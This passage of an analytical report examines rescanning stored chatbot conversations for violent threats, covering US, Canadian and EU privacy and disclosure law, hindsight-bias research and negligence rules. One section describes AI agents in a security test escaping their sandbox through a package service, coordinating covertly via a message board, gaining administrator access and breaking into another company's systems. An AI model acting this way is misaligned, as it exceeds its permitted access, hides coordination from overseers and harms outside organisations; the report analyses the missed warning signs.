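| *Miller* (Sixth Circuit, 2020) | Google's software matched two files attached to an email, and a detective opened them. | No warrant needed |
| *Wilson* (Ninth Circuit, 2021) | Google's software matched four attachments, and an officer opened them. | Warrant needed |
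| *Maher* (Second Circuit, 2024) | Google's software matched a file in an email account, and a police investigator opened it. | Warrant needed, but the court allowed the evidence because police had acted in good faith |

*Ackerman* conflicts less with *Reddick* and *Miller* than the table suggests, because the analyst also opened the message and three pictures that AOL's software hadn't matched. The court left open whether she could have opened only the matched picture.

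Courts disagree about what police learn from a hash match. In *Reddick*, the court compared opening the file to the chemical test in *Jacobsen*, since it only confirmed what the hash had already indicated. The *Miller* court found that a match made the detective virtually certain of what he would see, but the defendant had not challenged the reliability of hash matching. In *Wilson*, Google's report gave the pictures' general category but did not describe them. The officer learned new details by opening them and used those details to obtain search warrants. The *Maher* court reasoned that someone at Google had once viewed an identical picture, but that nobody there had viewed Maher's file. Defendants in Texas and California could therefore get different rulings on the same kind of match.

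### Text that a classifier has flagged

Police would have a weaker argument for opening a chat that only a classifier had flagged. A hash match points to a known illegal picture, but a score of 0.86 means only that the man's questions resemble text that the detector classifies as dangerous. In the earlier example of a billion chats, only 7.5% of the flags were correct even after two detectors had run, which is far from virtual certainty. The comparison with a chemical test also fails, because reading a chat reveals much more than whether it contains a plan to kill. Even under *Reddick* and *Miller*, police who received chats straight from a detector would probably need a warrant to read them.

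The simplest solution is for an employee to read the chat first. If she sends the police only what she read of the man's conversation, an officer who reads it learns nothing that she didn't already know, which should satisfy even the *Wilson* court. But if she attaches the rest of his account, officers may need a warrant for the conversations she hadn't opened, just as the analyst in *Ackerman* had no right to open the unmatched pictures. A language model's summary would be a harder case because, although it would give the police far more information than a hash match, *Wilson* and *Maher* both depended on whether an employee had looked.

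These rulings decide what prosecutors can use in court. Police can still act without a warrant to prevent an attack in a genuine emergency.

The cases also assume that the user had a reasonable expectation of privacy. The Supreme Court held in the 1970s that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for many records they give to a business, such as a bank. Lee (2026), in *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private*, similarly regards chats as a company's records, in which users can't claim the same privacy interest. That may go too far, since the Sixth Circuit extended protection to stored email in 2010 and the Supreme Court extended it to phone location records in 2018. In *Maher*, the court held that Google's terms, which said it might review content, had not ended the user's expectation of privacy against the government. But courts may treat chatbots differently from email, because an email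 provider carries messages to someone else, while a chatbot company receives them itself.

### If a minister asks for the search

The Fourth Amendment probably doesn't apply to Solomon's request that OpenAI re-review flagged accounts. He is a Canadian minister, and the amendment generally doesn't cover searches for a foreign government unless US officials play a substantial part. That reasoning wouldn't apply if a member of the US cabinet had made the same request.

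A defendant could then make a serious argument from *Skinner*. *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols in the wake of the Tumbler Ridge* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon and his colleagues threatened to change the law quickly if OpenAI did not improve its rules on going to the police. Solomon then asked for a specific review and wanted the results sent to the police. As with the optional railway tests in *Skinner*, the government had made its wishes clear and expected to receive some of what the company found.

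The company could answer that it had written the new referral criteria before the ministers got involved, that its own staff would decide which cases met them, and that it had its own reasons to look for dangerous users. Its staff had also read the flagged accounts long before the request, so reading them again would add little to the original private search. Rescanning everyone's chats at the government's request would be much harder to defend, since it would reach conversations that no employee had read and that the company might never have searched.

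Section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects people from unreasonable search or seizure by the state. Canada's Supreme Court set out a test for private searches in *R. v. M. (M.R.)* (1998), a case in which a school vice-principal searched a pupil for drugs while a police officer watched. The court asked whether the search would have happened in the same form and manner without the police, and decided that it would have.

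Under that test, a lot depends on what OpenAI was already doing. OpenAI didn't promise to reopen old cases in its February letter, which suggests that the re-review was Solomon's idea. But Solomon said Altman had told him that reassessments were already under way, and if so, the company might have done the re-review without him. The test was written for police involvement, but the Charter also binds ministers.

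If a court treated the re-review as a state search, the government would struggle to justify it. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on how a proposed online safety law would affect Charter rights, explains that a law authorising a search must balance privacy against the state's aim and intrude no more than reasonably necessary. A request made in a video call is not a law and, unlike a statute, gives courts nothing definite to review. Taylor Owen, who advises the government on online safety, told Osman that the threat of regulation was "the wrong approach" to making companies comply.

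Canadian courts also restrict what police may do after an entirely private search. In *Buhay* (2003), security guards at a bus station smelled marijuana in a rented locker, had it opened, found drugs and called the police, who seized them without a warrant. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the guards had acted privately but that the officers still needed a warrant, and it excluded the drugs from evidence. A court applying *Jacobsen* might well have upheld the seizure.

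Hannaford (2026), writing for the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, which opposes Bill C-34, cites two other rulings that favour users. In *Spencer* (2014), the court held that police need a warrant to get a subscriber's identity from an internet provider, even if the provider is willing to hand it over. In *Marakah* (2017), it held that the sender of a text message can keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in the copy on the recipient's phone. Together, these rulings make it hard to argue that the man lost his privacy by typing his questions to a company. The law is less settled when a company contacts the police unprompted, because in *Spencer* the police had asked for the information.

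### The emergency exception in US law

A company that finds a dangerous chat on its own still needs legal permission to disclose it. The Stored Communications Act, a US statute from 1986, prohibits email providers and similar services from disclosing what their users write, with some exceptions. One exception, section 2702(b)(8), allows but does not require a provider to give a government body communications that relate to an emergency if the provider believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure "without delay".

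Whether an old message justifies an emergency disclosure depends more on when the danger is expected than on when the message was written. If a user wrote last year that he would attack this October's fair, and a rescan found the message a week before the event, the company could reasonably treat it as an emergency. Few old chats are like that. Someone who wrote fourteen months ago that he would kill his neighbour "this weekend" has either already done it or didn't act when he said he would. An undated fantasy gives no reason to think the danger is greater today than on any other day since. A company that stored the chat for a year and then left it in a review queue for three weeks would also find it hard to explain why the police needed it immediately.

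The man's real conversation contains no threat, and the rescan flags it four weeks before the fair. Police might have time to get a warrant, but they can't ask for a chat they don't know exists. More recent messages from his account could make the case urgent, for example if they showed that he had bought a weapon.

The exception may not cover foreign police either. The Act defines a governmental entity as a federal, state or local body in the United States, so section 2702(b)(8), as written, doesn't let a provider send the text of a chat directly to the RCMP. This may be one reason OpenAI's information about the Brazilian farmer went through the FBI. The Act also allows disclosure with a user's consent, but a company that relied on consent would have to argue that users gave it by accepting its terms.

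### Whether the Act covers chatbots at all

The Act restricts two kinds of service. An *electronic communication service* lets users send or receive messages, and a *remote computing service* offers storage or processing to the public. A chatbot doesn't fit easily into either category.

A chatbot company uses its own software to answer a user's messages and doesn't carry them to another person. Courts have held that a business is not a communication service merely because customers write to it through a website, as a federal court in New York did in a 2005 case about JetBlue. A chatbot looks more like a remote computing service, since it processes text and often stores it. But the Stored Communications Act protects the contents held by such a service only if the provider may not access them for anything beyond storage and processing. A company that trains its models on chats may therefore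 be outside the Act. In 2024 a California appeals court held that the Act did not cover Snap and Meta because they used their customers' content for their own business purposes, and the state's supreme court then agreed to review the case. A business customer whose contract forbids training would have a better claim to protection than an ordinary user.

OpenAI relied on the Act when it tried to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats sealed in the California lawsuits. Faisal (2026) reports in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled against the company on 3 December 2026. She ordered the logs unsealed on 8 December, except for some identifying information and material that could help someone make weapons or explosives. The ruling doesn't establish that the Act excludes chatbots, because a court can reject a request for secrecy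 on other grounds.

If the Act protects chats from publication, as OpenAI argues, it also limits what the company can tell the police, and any referral that includes a user's words must fall under one of the Act's exceptions. If the Act doesn't apply, no comparable federal statute requires an emergency before a company discloses an old chat, and the main limits on disclosure are state law and the company's own promises.

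### Disclosure rules in Canada and the EU

Section 7(3)(e) of Canada's PIPEDA lets a company disclose personal information without consent to someone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security. If the person the information is about is alive, the company must tell them in writing without delay. This notice could warn a dangerous user that the company had reported them.

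Section 7(3)(d) suits old chats better because it doesn't require an emergency or a letter. A company may disclose information to a government institution on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe the information relates to an offence that someone has committed, is committing or is about to commit. A confession to an assault last year could qualify. The man's questions about gates and ambulances probably wouldn't, because they give little reason to believe he is about to commit a crime.

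In the EU, the Digital Services Act limits what governments can demand and imposes a reporting duty. Article 8 prohibits general obligations on *intermediary services*, such as hosts and internet providers, to monitor what they store or to look for illegal activity. A government therefore couldn't order a covered company to rescan its whole archive for violence. The company may still choose to do so, and under Article 7 it doesn't lose its liability shield merely because it investigates voluntarily and in good faith.

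Article 18 requires a hosting service to promptly inform the authorities when it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The duty applies whether the suspected crime has happened, is happening or is likely to happen, and there doesn't have to be an emergency. A covered company that rescans three years of chats could therefore have to make many reports. It is unclear whether a company becomes aware when its detector flags a chat or only when a person reads it. The second interpretation is more sensible, since most flags may be false.

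Article 18 of the Act covers only hosting services, so it applies to chatbots only if they count as hosting, which means storing information that a user provides, at the user's request. A saved chat history fits this definition fairly well, at least for the user's own messages. The opposing argument is that users come for the answers, which the company's model writes, and that storage is incidental. ChatGPT's search feature might separately count as a search engine under the Act, but that would not make Article 18 apply.

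Assuming that each law covers the company, the table shows how these rules apply to a user who wrote fourteen months ago that he had beaten his neighbour and would kill him that weekend. The neighbour is still alive, and nothing suggests a new threat.

| Rule | May or must the company report? | Does the old chat qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| US Stored Communications Act, section 2702(b)(8) | May | Probably not, because the weekend has passed |
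| PIPEDA, section 7(3)(e) | May, but must tell the user | Probably not, for the same reason |
| PIPEDA, section 7(3)(d) | May | Probably, because the beating was an offence |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Must | Probably, because the duty covers past crimes |

### Bills that would require reports

Canada's proposed Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, comes closest to a reporting law written for chatbots. The government introduced it in June 2026 after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on 5 December that a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and would consider amendments in the new year.

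Clause 17 of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would have a new Digital Safety Commission issue guidelines on when operators "should notify" the RCMP, but the bill doesn't oblige them to report threats. The guidelines would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This standard is lower than OpenAI's because the risk doesn't have to be imminent, so an undated plan in an old chat might meet it.

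Operators would also have to publish any criteria they have for notifying the police, the number of notifications and, generally, the agencies they notified. These disclosures would fill some of the gaps in OpenAI's figure of 200 referrals, but they wouldn't separate old matches from new ones unless later regulations required it. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes the requirement as a duty to disclose policies and statistics, not to report incidents.

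Hannaford argues that the bill would nevertheless lead to large-scale monitoring of private conversations. His argument is reasonable for live chats, because clause 51 would require a chatbot to interrupt a user who expresses an intention to kill and direct them to a crisis service where a human is available. A company can't do that without detecting such statements automatically. But the duty to interrupt can't apply to conversations that have already ended, and under clause 12 nothing in the law requires operators to search proactively for harmful content, so the bill doesn't support compulsory rescans.

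Two provisions could still affect stored chats. The notification guidelines would apply to content that exists "on the service", which could include an old chat that a company finds by rescanning voluntarily. Clause 52 allows regulations to require other measures when a user expresses an intention to kill, and these might include police reports. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) criticises the government for leaving dozens of important issues to future regulations.

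British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but thought it fell short, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). Others who want stronger rules are wary of compulsory reporting. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy at McGill University, which Owen founded, supports regulating chatbots but warns that a duty to monitor and report private conversations raises serious privacy and Charter concerns. The bill's approach to reporting is close to what Geist recommended after the shooting in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, which argued that companies should disclose their standards and publish yearly totals.

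A separate Canadian bill, C-22, concerns police who already know whose data they want. As Geist explains, it would let courts authorise requests for subscriber and transmission data held abroad. This data doesn't include the text of chats. In late November, a Senate committee amended the government's "lawful access" bill to strengthen its privacy safeguards (Bronskill, 2026, *Senate committee makes amendments to Liberal government's 'lawful access' bill*).

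In the United States, state proposals mostly concern how a chatbot responds to a user in crisis or how companies report problems with their products. California's proposed PAUSE Act would require companion chatbots to respond to statements that reasonably indicate an intent to harm oneself or others, beginning with a warning to the user, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Illinois's *SB3261* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026) would create a channel for reporting safety incidents involving AI models or chatbots to the attorney general. California's SB 53, already in force, requires large developers to report critical incidents such as losing control of a model, but a user's plan to attack a fair would not count as one. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) sorts state and federal bills under six headings, including age checks and harm prevention,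 but none of the headings is specifically about reporting users to the police.

China already imposes a broader duty on providers. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require a provider that discovers a user doing something illegal with the service to keep records and report it to the authorities. Because discovery triggers the duty, a rescan could presumably lead to reports about old chats, but the rules don't explicitly require companies to search them.

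US lawmakers have a practical reason not to order rescans. As long as companies choose whether to search, courts can treat what they find as the results of a private search. If a statute required every company to run new detectors over its archive to catch attackers, defendants would argue that the government had searched millions of people's conversations without a warrant. This could make attackers harder to convict.

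## Hindsight bias and what could have been detected earlier

Suppose the man who asked a chatbot about his town's fair in March attacks the fair in October, before the company has rescanned any conversations. In November, a new detector scores that conversation 0.86. Reporters would probably write that the attack had been detectable for seven months, and the victims' families might sue. But "detectable" can mean four things, and the November score supports only one.

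### Four meanings of "it was detectable"

The table applies the four meanings to the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system had flagged, and to the man's conversation, which no system flagged.

| Meaning | The shooter's first account, June 2025 | The man's conversation, March |
|---|---|---|
| The sign was in the text | Apparently, since the messages reportedly referred to gun violence | Only weakly, in three ordinary questions |
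| Tools of the time could have found it | Yes, because one did | Unknown until someone tests a tool from that time |
| A tool did flag it | Yes, and staff then read the messages | No, it scored 0.31 and the threshold was 0.80 |
| The rules of the time called for action | They called for a ban but not for a referral, according to OpenAI; the plaintiffs dispute this | No rule covered such questions |

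The November score shows at most that the sign was in the text. To find out whether tools of the time could have found it, the company could run a detector that existed in March, such as one that another firm was selling. It could also rerun its own March detector, if it kept a copy. If that detector now flags the conversation, the company had a good enough tool and must have used it wrongly, for example by leaving some traffic unscanned.

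The headline of BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* adds "in hindsight", which is a little misleading because the company was describing a change in its rules rather than the effect of learning of the shooting.

A company can also follow its own rules and still deserve blame if the rules were unreasonable. To judge that fairly, people have to imagine what a sensible company would have decided without knowing about the attack, and experiments suggest they are bad at this.

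### How a known outcome changes people's estimates

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency, once an outcome is known, to think it was more foreseeable than it was. The classic experiments are in Fischhoff's 1975 paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Students read a passage about a war between British and Gurkha forces that began in 1814. Those who weren't told the result put the chance of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those who were also told that the British had won put it at 57.2%. Other groups were falsely told that the Gurkhas had won or that the war had ended in a stalemate, and they also rated the result they were given as more likely.

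Fischhoff also used a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read that an outcome occurred rated it as more likely than students who hadn't, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Reading about the outcome raised its rated odds by a larger factor when it had seemed less likely beforehand. Hindsight bias could therefore be especially strong when people judge missed attacks, which are extremely unlikely beforehand.

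Knowing the result also changed which details seemed important. Students who read that the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers learned caution after early defeats. A reviewer who knows about the attack on the fair may likewise focus on the man's question about ambulances and forget that he said he was writing a short story.

In another experiment, Fischhoff told students the result but asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. They still overestimated what they would have known. A company therefore can't correct hindsight bias by asking its reviewers to ignore the attack.

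Attempts to repeat that experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, from 2021, had 890 participants and found a medium-sized effect, with an average difference of 0.60 standard deviations. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, although pooling all their comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The other failure may be the same experiment, because it also looked at symptoms of depression and its main result is described in almost the same words.

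A 2004 meta-analysis by Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies of hindsight bias and estimated an effect size of 0.39. The bias is probably real but moderate, and its strength varies. Experiments using short passages about an old war can't establish how strong it is after a school shooting.

Hindsight bias can distort a company's expectations as well as its view of the past. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) warns that people who underestimate how much they had to learn become overconfident. Staff who find every missed conversation obvious afterwards may expect to recognize the next dangerous one easily.

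### Judging a decision by its result

People can also blame a decision more after a bad result even when they know exactly how likely that result was. Psychologists call this *outcome bias*. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 students 15 short medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have an operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. The students rated the quality of that decision from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). When the man survived, the average rating was 0.85. When he died, it was −0.05, although the doctor had known the same facts.

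Across all pairs of cases that differed only in the result, students rated the successful version higher 44% of the time, the unsuccessful one higher 9% of the time, and the two equally the rest of the time. Twenty students is a tiny sample, but the finding has held up well. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people and found a larger effect, perhaps partly because each person saw only one version of a case and so couldn't match an earlier answer. The effect appeared even among people who said that results shouldn't count.

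It is easy to make the same mistake when judging OpenAI's decision not to call the police in June 2025. If the account's owner had never hurt anyone, few people would have heard about the decision, and some of them might have praised the company's restraint.

However, outcomes are sometimes fair evidence about the quality of a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that a judge who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably learn from the outcome, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to hide that knowledge. Sanchirico (2003) argues in *Finding Error* that researchers have often failed to separate this rational inference from bias. Suppose careful companies miss 10% of dangerous users, careless ones miss 40%, and half of all companies are careless. Someone who learns only that a company missed a dangerous user should raise their estimate of the chance that it was careless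 from 50% to 80%.

That inference weakens as more of the record becomes available. If outsiders can read the conversation, its score, the staff's notes and the rules in force, they can judge the company's care directly and learn little more from the attack itself. A company that keeps all of this secret has little ground to object when people judge it by the result.

### Floods, violent patients and missed tumours

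Courts face this problem whenever they judge a precaution that someone didn't take. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested it on 76 students with a story about a drawbridge. A city could pay $100,000 a year for an operator to watch the river in winter and raise the bridge if debris threatened to cause a flood. A flood would cost $1 million. The students had to apply US judge Learned Hand's 1947 rule, which requires a precaution if it costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. The operator was therefore worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%.

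| What the students were told | Number of students | Share who thought the city should hire, or should have hired, the operator |
|---|---|---|
| The city is still deciding | 25 | 24% |
| The city hired nobody, and a flood followed | 26 | 58% |
| The same, with the judge warning about hindsight | 25 | 56% |

Three quarters of the students in the first group thought the precaution was unnecessary, but most of those who knew about the flood found the city negligent for not taking it. The comparison isn't perfect, because the first group heard the evidence at a planning meeting and the others at a trial, where people may look for someone to blame. The students also decided alone, whereas a jury would have discussed the case.

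The judge's warning made almost no difference. In a later experiment, jurors who received a warning before they heard the evidence showed significantly less bias, so timing may matter. Kamin and Rachlinski also note that other researchers had some success by having people write down reasons why things might have turned out differently, instead of just imagining a different outcome.

The closest parallel to a chatbot company is a therapist with a dangerous patient. *Determinations of Negligence and the Hindsight Bias* (Labine and Labine, 1996) describes a study in which 297 members of the public read about therapists treating patients who might become violent. Some read that the patient became violent, some read that he didn't, and some were not told what happened. Those who read that he became violent thought the violence had been more foreseeable and the therapist's actions less reasonable,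 and they were more likely to find the therapist negligent.

It is less clear whether training protects people. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a 2016 study that found the bias in professional judges. In another study, 235 psychiatrists reviewed the files of a suicidal patient and a potentially violent one. Those who knew that a death had followed rated the risk higher, but they weren't significantly more likely to call the care substandard. *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts* (Weber, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) found the bias in 52 novices who assessed an offender's risk of reoffending, but not in 49 professionals. The researchers split the professionals among three conditions, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. Making the novices aware of the bias reduced it.

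Radiologists have measured how much more people see when they know the answer. In 2000, Linda Warren Burhenne and colleagues published a study of 427 women whose breast cancer was found at screening and who had earlier mammograms on file. Radiologists who knew about the cancer could see it on 67% of the earlier images. Other radiologists, who read all the earlier images without knowing, found only 27% suspicious enough to call the woman back. About six in ten of the tumours visible in hindsight would therefore have been missed by a competent reader at the time.

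The researchers also ran detection software over the old images, much like rescanning stored conversations with a new detector. The software marked the cancer in 77% of the cases that the blind readers would have called back. Without the blind readings, the researchers might have counted every tumour visible in hindsight as an error by the original radiologist.

### The missed signs before the Hugging Face break-in

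In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems while working on ExploitGym, a test of whether they can find and use security flaws. They had escaped through Artifactory, a service that was supposed to let them download software packages. OpenAI has said what it should have noticed, and its August technical report gives dates for what the models did and what staff knew.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI knew |
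|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents leave one another notes in Artifactory and use it to reach the internet | An internal team sees an agent doing both |
| 27 June | Probing of the internal network sets off an alert | Responders trace it to the test and find the agents' message board, but on-call staff advise that the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after heavy agent activity crashes Artifactory | Responders find that someone has gained administrator access, but their leaders don't grasp the importance of the message board |
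| 7–8 July | Security tests resume, and agents build a new message board | Apparently nothing |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Apparently nothing |
| 19 July | An alert reports unusual use of login details | Staff investigate and connect the agents to Hugging Face the next day |

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Three days later, OpenAI found out that its own models were responsible.

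OpenAI's two accounts of the early signs, published the same day, differ by one word. In its blog post, OpenAI writes that with the benefit of hindsight some of them "should have triggered an earlier response", but in its technical report it writes that they "could have". By writing "should", OpenAI admits that staff made a mistake, not only that an earlier response was possible. Axios and Fortune quoted the weaker "could have".

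Critics argue that the monitoring OpenAI routinely applies to its customers' traffic would have caught the agents. OpenAI largely agrees, and its technical report describes how its production safeguards would have detected the incident. One of these safeguards, a set of classifiers that block dangerous hacking, would have flagged the models' answers in ExploitGym as unsafe. But like Anthropic's cyberattack classifiers, it would presumably have flagged harmless security tests too.

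A better candidate is a system in which another model reviews risky actions before they happen. In early experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. Neither OpenAI nor its critics say how many harmless actions it would also have flagged.

The critics' strongest complaint is that staff saw the message board several times and let the tests continue, and it doesn't depend on better monitoring. By 27 June the sign was in the records, a tool had flagged it, and people had worked out what it meant. But they had no rule requiring them to stop the test or alert someone senior. OpenAI is now writing rules for when staff must escalate a concern, which suggests that the old ones were vague or didn't exist.

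Whether this complaint is itself hindsight depends partly on how many similar alerts the staff handled that month and how many came to nothing, which OpenAI hasn't published. The on-call staff couldn't fairly be expected to foresee a break-in at another company. But the agents had already got around the limits on their network access. That was a serious failure of the test whatever happened next, and someone who knew nothing about Hugging Face could have concluded on 27 June that the people in charge needed to hear about it.

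### How a blind re-review works

A company can copy the radiologists' method to find out whether reviewers would have recognised dangerous conversations at the time. Suppose it knows of ten users who later committed violence. Staff collect what each user had written by a particular date, remove names, and mix these ten files with 990 others. The other files should come from the same period and resemble the ten in length and subject, including violent fiction, angry jokes and questions about weapons. Reviewers who don't know which files are which then read all 1,000 and apply the rules that were in force at the time. They record what they would do, and why, before anyone tells them the outcomes.

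In this invented example, the reviewers flag eight of the ten files and 200 of the rest.

| | Reviewers flag it | Reviewers pass it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence followed | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| No known violence | 200 | 790 | 990 |
| Total | 208 | 792 | 1,000 |

The reviewers recognised 80% of the attackers, but only 8 of their 208 flags (3.8%) were right. Precision would be even lower outside the experiment, because the company chose files in which one user in 100 became violent. If the true share among similar files is one in 10,000 and the reviewers make errors at the same rates, only about one flag in 2,500 will be right. The share of users who become violent is lower still in an archive of ordinary chats, such as the billion conversations in the earlier example.

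Reviewers flagged 80% of the dangerous files and only 20% of the others, so these results would still show that the text contained a real sign of danger. If they had flagged only two of the ten dangerous files, the two rates would have been equal, and reading the files would have been no better than guessing. But with only ten dangerous files, the true rate behind the 80% could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 97%.

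Whether the company should have acted depends on what the action was. If a flag only meant that a more experienced colleague read the file, finding eight attackers might justify 200 unnecessary readings. If it meant a call to the police, officers would have investigated 200 people with no known violence. The results can therefore support the claim that staff should have looked more closely and undermine the claim that they should have called the police.

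The company can learn more from the experiment by adding two groups. If a second group reads the files under today's rules, the difference between it and the first group shows how much the rule change matters. A third group could learn the outcomes before reading. If it calls all ten attackers obvious while the blind group flagged eight, hindsight probably explains some of the difference.

The method works badly for famous cases. Once the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations are public, many reviewers will recognise them even without her name. If the reviewer is a language model, its training data may also include text about the case, so the company would need a model trained before the shooting.

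Reviewers in an experiment may also be more alert than staff on an ordinary shift. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looked for tools in pictures of cluttered objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Far fewer than one in 100 of the users real reviewers see are dangerous, so a blind re-review probably overstates how many they would have caught.

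### Whether a rescan proves that a company was negligent

To win a negligence case in the United States, victims generally have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused their injuries through that failure. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot company owes such a duty to strangers whom its users attack. If it does, a court is supposed to judge the company by what it knew or should have known before the attack. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* warns that hindsight bias and outcome bias both make this very hard for jurors.

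A rescan that flags the man's conversation in November is weak evidence of negligence in March, because it doesn't show that anyone could have built the detector by March. The evidence is stronger if a similar detector was already on sale then. The company couldn't avoid liability simply by showing that its competitors didn't use one either. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, Hand's court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners hadn't yet adopted them.

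The strongest evidence that a threat could have been detected earlier would be an old flag that staff ignored or a rule that they broke. A rescan might uncover records of either, but those records would have existed without it.

Hand's rule also shows why a blind re-review would be useful in court. The burden of a precaution should include the harm it does to other people, so a court deciding whether the company should have used a stricter detector should count the users that detector would have wrongly flagged. In the example, the families would point to the eight attackers, and the company would point to the other 200 people. The families would also have to show that a flag would have prevented the attack, which is hard if the flag would have come many months before it and the police might have found no grounds to act.

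### How evidence law treats later improvements

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence stops victims from using a later safety improvement to prove negligence. If the company installs a better detector after the attack on the fair, the families can't cite the upgrade as proof that the old detector was inadequate. The official notes to the rule, quoting an English judgment of 1869, reject the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before". The rule also aims to avoid discouraging safety improvements.

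However, it still lets victims use an improvement for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company denies that. If the company's lawyers say that no detector could have recognised the man's questions as a danger, the families could ask to tell the jury about the one that did, although a detector from November doesn't prove that anyone could have built it in March.

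Rule 407 also covers only measures a company takes after the injury. If OpenAI's looser referral criteria were already in force at the time of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the rule probably wouldn't keep them out of the trials in San Francisco. The families could argue that OpenAI had the account on file and would have reported it under those criteria, but didn't go back to check it.

Rule 407 gives the results of a rescan less protection than it gives the new detector. Several federal appeals courts have held that the rule covers repairs but not the tests and reports a company produces while investigating an accident. A judge could therefore exclude evidence that the company upgraded its detector but admit a report that the new one found 40 conversations the old one missed.

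### Whether fear of lawsuits stops companies from looking

A cautious lawyer might advise against writing that report, or against running the rescan at all. The company could have its lawyers direct the rescan and claim that the analysis is confidential, but this wouldn't protect the conversations themselves, and it would make the results harder to share with researchers or the public. Some US courts have recognised a separate privilege for honest self-criticism, but in 1992 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, refused to apply such a privilege to a cruise line's routine safety reviews. It reasoned that companies have good reasons to do these reviews anyway, including avoiding future lawsuits.

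That reasoning fits rescans fairly well. Once victims obtain the man's conversation in a lawsuit, their own expert can run a new detector on it, so the company gains little by refusing to run one itself. Refusing mainly keeps the company from learning about cases that nobody else has noticed, and some of those users may not have hurt anyone yet. A rescan that finds such a person in time could prevent both the attack and the lawsuit. But rescanning also creates a risk, because a company that finds a specific danger and does nothing will be much easier to blame than one that never knew.

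There is little direct evidence about how companies weigh these risks. Anthropic searched its test records and disclosed incidents that the affected organisations it first contacted hadn't noticed, so fear of blame doesn't always prevent disclosure. Those incidents involved computer systems, however, and a company might be less open about conversations that came before a killing. OpenAI's silence about the re-review that Solomon requested could be due to legal advice, or the company could have never carried it out.

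US hospitals faced a similar conflict over medical errors. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets them share analyses of what went wrong through approved organisations and generally keeps those analyses out of lawsuits. Patients can still obtain their original medical records. A comparable law for chatbot companies could protect the analysis of a rescan while keeping the conversations, old flags and staff notes available to victims. It would let companies hide how many dangerous conversations their detectors had missed unless it also required them to publish the totals.

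## What to do with an old match and how to limit a rescan

People may blame a company for ignoring what a rescan finds, so the company should decide beforehand how to handle an *old match*, a dangerous conversation found weeks, months or years after the user wrote it.

### Five responses

The least intrusive response is to use the match to improve the detector. Staff can rewrite the conversation so that it no longer identifies anyone, and nothing happens to the user. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and the company used what it learned from each one to strengthen its safeguards. An old match is almost as useful for this purpose as a new one, because a plan from two years ago still shows how people write about plans.

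The company can also close the account or block certain subjects on it, but this helps only if the person still uses the account. Even then, someone whose account is closed can open another, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did.

Contacting the user might help someone who is still in crisis. But a user who gets a message eight months later mainly learns that a stranger has read their chat, and a dangerous user gets time to destroy evidence.

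A warning lets a possible victim take precautions, such as staying with a friend. But the company has to know who the victim is, and a mistaken warning can frighten someone for years.

A referral to the police is usually the most intrusive response, because officers can search a home or arrest someone and the company can't take the report back. US emergency disclosure law may also rule out a referral if the danger has passed. Warning a neighbour can be more intrusive, though, if the neighbour is frightened and tells others on the street, when the police could have made discreet inquiries.

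### How a match loses its value

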